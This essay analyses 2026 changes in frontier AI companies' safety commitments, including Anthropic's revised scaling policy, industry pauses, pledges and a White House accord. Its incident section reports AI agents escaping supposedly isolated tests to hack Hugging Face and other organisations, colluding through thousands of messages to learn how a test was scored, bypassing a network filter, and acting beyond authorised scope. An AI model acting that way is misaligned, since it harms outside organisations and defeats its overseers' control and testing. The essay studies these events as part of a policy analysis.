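Leading companies have given themselves more room to relax their safety commitments, and Anthropic is the clearest example. It once committed to pausing development if it couldn't make its models acceptably safe, whatever its rivals did. It withdrew that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

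Anthropic has made an argument that resembles the worry about reckless laggards. It wrote that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It argued that responsible developers would then lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier, and that the world could end up less safe.

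The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The two lists differ most for AI that could take over the work of large research teams. For such AI, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong case that even attackers backed by the most powerful states couldn't misuse or steal its models. Anthropic itself promises to pursue ambitious security research, monitor its own development work extensively and publish risk reports. It has also made some commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

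The Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe similar changes elsewhere. They say that OpenAI's safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour, and that Google DeepMind has in effect voided the commitments to pause in earlier versions of its framework. They also criticise Meta for retreating from such commitments. One reviewer concluded more generally that companies don't consider themselves bound to apply their rules strictly when competitors don't apply similar ones.

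These clauses may have changed since June, when the reviewers' evidence ended. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was revising its framework after a serious incident (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

A clause like this is somewhat similar to the Conditionally Safe strategy, because it ties a developer's precautions to what its rivals do. But it gives the company an option rather than an obligation. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

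### Attributing a policy change to a rival

To show that a laggard made a leader relax, one would have to find a precaution the leader actually dropped and show that the leader would have kept it if the laggard had behaved better. The change in Anthropic's policy does not show this. The company gave up a promise about future conduct and wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was not responding to a particular reckless release.

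A laggard could still have influenced Anthropic's policy change. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a close rival is enough to make a leader take fewer precautions, and Anthropic may have reasoned similarly about rivals it expected to appear. But when Anthropic changed its policy, open-weight models were generally, if anything, falling slightly further behind, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model would let a leader take more precautions.

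It is also unclear which rivals Anthropic had in mind. In Epoch's figures for May 2026, a four-month lag corresponds to eight points, or about two points per month. At that rate, Claude Opus 4.7 was about six weeks (three points) behind GPT-5.5 Pro and more than two months (nearly five points) ahead of Kimi K2.6. These scores are uncertain, but they suggest that a company in Anthropic's position faces a greater threat from another leader than from a laggard. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a leader had relaxed its safety norms because of its equals or because of laggards.

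Anthropic had other reasons for changing its policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, identifies a perverse incentive in the old policy that would have existed even without competitors. Declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a motive not to declare it.

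The timing fits that explanation too. Two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the policy's thresholds for AI that can do AI research, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Anthropic's own progress was therefore bringing the old commitments closer to taking effect.

How much Anthropic gave up is disputed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people who pushed for the change noted that earlier versions had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. A commenter on the post recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argued that the company broke promises others had relied on, and that this would make it harder for laboratories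 and governments to trust one another.

If thezvi is right, the change could weaken a safety norm even if Anthropic took as many precautions as before, because a norm also depends on what developers expect of one another. Anthropic, a leading developer, would have damaged those expectations.

The reviewers' grades for the leaders' safety frameworks changed little between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic rose from a C+ to a B−, OpenAI stayed at a C+ and Google DeepMind fell from a C+ to a C. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic's grade rose anyway, presumably because its new framework is more detailed in other respects.

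The leaders did change their practice on military work. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models. The Future of Life Institute describes them as joining xAI and Mistral, two of its three lowest-ranked companies, in seeking defence partnerships. This is consistent with leaders copying laggards, but also with all six companies responding to the same demand from governments. Anthropic, however, lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

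### Lapses at the leading companies

The most serious known safety failures of 2026 happened at leading companies, and none of them needs a laggard to explain it.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

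Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. Later that month, an OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

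The immediate causes were technical, such as badly configured tests and isolation that didn't work. Competition might still have contributed by making staff hurry. If so, the pressure could as easily have come from another leading developer as from a company further behind.

Leaders also face this danger because their agents are more capable. An agent has to be very capable to break out of a test and into another company's systems, so the same mistake in a weaker developer's test might have done no harm. This fits the models in which the leading project is the main source of danger.

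These incidents do not show that leaders are more careless than laggards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind get the best grades for sharing information, and outsiders are more likely to learn about failures at companies that disclose them. xAI or DeepSeek could have had similar incidents that outsiders haven't heard about.

### Pauses

A series of pauses followed the incidents. OpenAI described the August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters covered the cancelled release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The table also includes two acts of restraint by Anthropic that didn't follow an incident.

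| Month in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Mythos could expose security flaws to attackers |
| August | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until August 28 | After the attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and some riskier training, for several weeks | After the break-ins during its tests |
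| September | OpenAI | Other training and tool use by its most capable models | After an agent got around a network filter |
| September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| November | Anthropic | Training of its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

(The Associated Press instead linked OpenAI's September pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.)

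These cases are the best evidence that leaders can slow down while laggards continue. Neither company waited for its rivals to stop first, although both had written rules that allowed them to take rivals into account. But the August pauses were short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, less than a week later.

Most of the pauses followed a company's own failures, so they are better evidence of how leaders respond to accidents than of whether leaders are committed to a norm. In August and September, the companies behaved rather like developers in the race game, who fear only their own setbacks, so there is less reason to expect restraint from a leader that has had no recent accident and sees a rival gaining on it.

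### Pledges

The leaders' public support for slowing down was at first heavily conditional. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause, but no company offered to go first. The Future of Life Institute points out that each proposal depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms outsiders could verify.

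The July letter "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", added to the calls for restraint, but companies give up little by making such calls. The essay also included a more useful, unilateral commitment by Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", but this statement did not commit xAI to any action.

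This is a small example of leaders matching each other's precautions rather than their shortcuts. It is easier to check than most pledges because outsiders can see whether evaluators have been let in. Fudenberg and Koh suggest this safeguard against secret sprints.

According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with the call for a general slowdown and suggested that the industry didn't need one. He mentioned that Meta had delayed a model on its own because of safety and security concerns, so his position is closer to "each company should decide for itself" than to a defence of cutting corners. It still matters for the norm, because a company only slightly behind the leaders had publicly declined to promise to slow down with them.

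On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord isn't legally enforceable, and in the race models an unenforced pledge adds no protection.

The accord's limited membership is as much of a problem as its lack of enforcement. Apart from Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, the signatories are the five companies that had already published safety frameworks. The four companies without one, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba from China and Mistral from France, did not sign. The accord might improve the conduct of xAI, which has a failing grade, but it doesn't cover the other companies that a leading developer worried about careless laggards would most want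 to include.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to make the model harder to steal and better at following human intentions and values. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* adds that the first stage of training would move from November to January 2027.

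Some accounts, such as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), describe the step as a pause in releases. The difference matters for the race because a company that holds back a finished model can keep improving it and using it internally, whereas one that postpones training slows its progress.

Anthropic's six-week delay is the strongest case of a leader raising its standards despite competition from rivals. Amodei described it as a precaution, not a response to an incident. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and it was moving more than 100 others. At a rate of progress of two points per month on Epoch's index, six weeks amounts to about three points, roughly the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the spring.

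Anthropic had been listed on the stock market for less than two weeks, and Nolan reported that its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to other news, but the rise doesn't suggest that the market forces a leader to match every rival's speed.

Anthropic also had reasons to act that had little to do with a safety norm. Several well-known safety researchers had left or broken with the company, and more than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day of its stock market debut. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. It is therefore as difficult to attribute a tightening of standards to principle as it is to attribute a relaxation to a laggard's influence.

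In April, Anthropic also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to approve the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports. The company reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that, almost three months ahead of its target date, it had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic itself judged that it had met this goal.

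Amodei thinks restraint should go much further if it binds every developer. He suggested requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days on its own. A 90-day wait would use up three quarters of a four-month lead over open-weight developers if those developers didn't slow down, while a 14-day wait would use up about an eighth. Amodei also wants the law to require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, which suggests that he doesn't expect voluntary promises to be enough. He has urged the federal government to provide for pauses in training too (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

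The announcement came too late in the year to show how rivals would respond. Anthropic has said it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If a competitor gained ground during the delay and Anthropic began training with its security work unfinished, that would be better evidence of matching than anything in the 2026 record. It would be evidence about laggards only if the competitor were one of them.
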